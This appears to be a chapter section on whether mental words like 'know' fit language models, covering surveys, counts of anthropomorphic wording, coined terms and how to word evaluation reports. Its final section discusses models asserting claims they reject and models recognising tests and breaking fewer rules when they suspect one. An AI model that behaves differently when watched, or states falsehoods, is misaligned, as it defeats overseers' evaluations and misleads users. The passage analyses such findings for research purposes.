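A short video can shift these ratings. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed people either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three stances. One video explained the mechanism that generates text, one described the tasks that models are good for, and one presented models as possible companions with intentions of their own. The 470 participants, none of them AI specialists, then rated how far language models had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and Chen and colleagues found the same with 604 people nine months later.

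Survey answers therefore partly reflect what people have recently heard. But the video about how models work didn't lower the ratings, which is weak evidence against the idea that people attribute mental capacities to models only because nobody has explained the mechanism to them.

### Counting the words in print

Published text shows how people use the words unprompted. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers 601 abstracts from a 2022 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and 49 news articles from May and June 2023. Annotators marked each claim about an AI system as free of human-like wording, ambiguous or explicitly human-like. "The model learnt the class labels" is ambiguous, because experts read "learnt" as a technical term and other readers may not. "Knows", "understands",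 "says" and "writes" are explicitly human-like.

| | Research abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with no human-like wording | 77.3% | 75.5% |
| Claims with ambiguous wording | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Claims with explicit wording | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Documents with at least one explicit claim | 12.6% | 46.9% |

The last row overstates the difference between journalists and researchers. News articles in this collection contained about 15 claims on average and abstracts about six, so an article had more chances to include an explicit one. Per claim, journalists used explicit wording about two and a half times as often as researchers. The published summary puts the share of research abstracts with some human-like wording at 74%, but the detailed counts add up to 64%.

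Shardlow and colleagues then trained a model to score abstracts for human-like wording and ran it on nearly 45,000 abstracts from 1991 to 2023. The average score rose over time at every conference they examined. The trend is probably real, but the scores are rough, since the model explained only about 23% of the variation in the annotators' scores on abstracts it hadn't seen. Research topics also shifted from linguistics towards machine learning over those years, and "learning" is one of the words that raise the score.

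According to a summary of the later study *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, 45.5% of news articles about language models present the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% do so in explicitly mental terms. The 8.8% figure is far below the 46.9% in the table, seemingly in large part because the two studies counted different things. Writing that ChatGPT "says" something counts as explicit wording in the earlier study, even though it mentions no mental state. Neither study gives a separate rate for "knows", so they show that human-like wording is common but are weaker evidence of how often writers credit models with knowledge.

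### When a common habit is evidence

Grzankowski and colleagues, who hold a view they call modest inflationism, treat common usage as evidence. They argue that a theory that contradicts common usage has to explain why so many people are wrong, but they accept that everyone who thinks language models have minds may be mistaken.

Whether people's use of a word is good evidence about its meaning depends on why they use it. Suppose everyone who visits a shop calls the wax fruit in its window apples. This doesn't show that "apple" covers wax fruit, because they would take the word back if they touched one. It would be some evidence about the word if they still called the fruit apples after touching it. Similarly, people who say that a chatbot knows the capital of France because they imagine something like a person at the other end are mistaken about chatbots. What people say is better evidence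 about "know" if they say it because the chatbot gives the right answer however they ask, and would keep saying it after learning how the chatbot works.

By this standard, researchers' usage should count for more than the public's. The team behind the pre-1931 model understood how it worked and still wrote that it "clearly knew" about Roosevelt's presidency. But researchers may be speaking loosely. Grzankowski and colleagues know of no systematic study of what scientists mean by such sentences, and they propose taking them literally unless another reading is more plausible. Another reading is clearly more plausible in some cases, such as the technical term "language confusion".

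Ordinary users may not mean it literally either when they say "the chatbot thinks." *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to artificial systems that they acknowledge don't have them. If so, a count of how often people use such phrases greatly overstates how many would defend them as literally true. Even sincere agreement that chatbots think is weaker evidence for using mental words than their success in helping people predict what an assistant will do. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out the argument that this predictive success justifies the words, and that argument doesn't depend on how many people use them.

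### Renaming what models do

Some critics think the vocabulary itself is a problem. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND", and so assumed what the programs were supposed to show. He called such names wishful mnemonics. He suggested calling the procedure something like "G0034" instead and seeing whether researchers could still convince anyone that it understood anything.

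McDermott's test is still useful. Some early truth probes failed on negated sentences. If the researchers had called the quantity they measured G0034 instead of "truth", they might have asked sooner what else it could be tracking. The test still allows the word "truth" when the evidence supports it, and later probes have provided some of that evidence.

Others want writers to replace human-like wording in general. Glessmer (2026) lists replacements such as "image labeling" instead of "image recognition", "output" instead of "answer", and "the students used ChatGPT" instead of "ChatGPT assisted students". The last change is meant to make clear who is acting. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* argues that making the system the subject of a sentence hides the responsibility of the people who build and use it. This is a good reason to rewrite a sentence about who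 did something, but it applies less to a sentence about what information a model has. The wording may also affect readers less than critics fear. Shardlow and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanna Inie and others in which human-like wording alone didn't affect how much people trusted a system.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can’t Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new words instead of borrowing plainer ones. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network, later called the "sentiment neuron", whose activity roughly matched whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write its concept as "sentiment" with a subscript M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

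One argument for coining new words is that they can be combined to form others. People could manage without the word "house" by describing one each time, but then they couldn't easily form words like "houseboat". It is a reply to the objection that existing words are enough because people can always describe a new thing at greater length. A good new word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be used often.

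Researchers can also teach a model a new word by keeping the network's weights fixed and training only the vector for that word, until a prompt containing it produces the kind of response in the training examples. In Hewitt's *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the examples were very short, one-sentence responses. When asked for synonyms of the new word, a small Gemma model offered "lack". This looked like an error until the researchers asked for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu and got "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Pro also responded more briefly than usual. An English word can thus affect a model in a way no English speaker would expect, which is a reason for caution when asking a model whether it "knows" something or is "confused".

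Philosophers have already coined words of this kind for belief, including Chalmers's "quasi-belief" and Schwitzgebel's belief*. "Know" with a subscript M could similarly stand for a high score on integration, which would avoid the objections that the claim might be false or that the model can't give reasons. But a new word is useless without a definition, and anyone who has the definition could just report the score. A new word would also hide a real similarity if models turned out to know things much as people do.

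### Rewording an evaluation report

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes the phrase "assert claims it knows to be false". A plainer version might be "assert claims that it rejects when asked about them without such instructions", if the testers checked this. The new version still separates lies from mistakes fairly well, and it describes the evidence. It drops the accusation of dishonesty, which would need more evidence than two inconsistent answers.

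Testers also report that models knew or suspected that they were being tested, and here more depends on the verb. These are three ways to describe the same model, with the findings that would justify each:

| Wording | What the testers should have found |
|---|---|
| It wrote that it was probably being tested. | The statement appears in its written reasoning. |
| It suspected that it was being tested. | It also behaved accordingly, for instance by taking fewer risks. |
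| It knew that it was being tested. | It also rarely made the same judgement about real tasks. |

The last condition is easy to forget because a model that says it is being tested is always right during a test. Suppose a model writes this in 60 of 100 tests and in 55 of 100 real tasks (these figures are invented). It would then be right in 60 of 115 cases, or 52%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. If it wrote this in only 5 of the real tasks, it would be right in 60 of 65 cases, or 92%, and a reliabilist could reasonably say that it knew it was being tested.

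A careful tester could avoid the verb "knew" by writing, "In 60 of 100 tests and 5 of 100 real tasks, the model wrote that it was probably being tested, and in those runs it broke fewer rules." This is more informative, and anyone can check it, but it covers only those runs. Someone who reads that the model "knew" will also expect it to recognise other tests, perhaps without writing anything down, and will doubt that its good behaviour would continue in real use. Those predictions are the main reason to report the finding, so a tester who believes them should state them separately and say how they could be checked.
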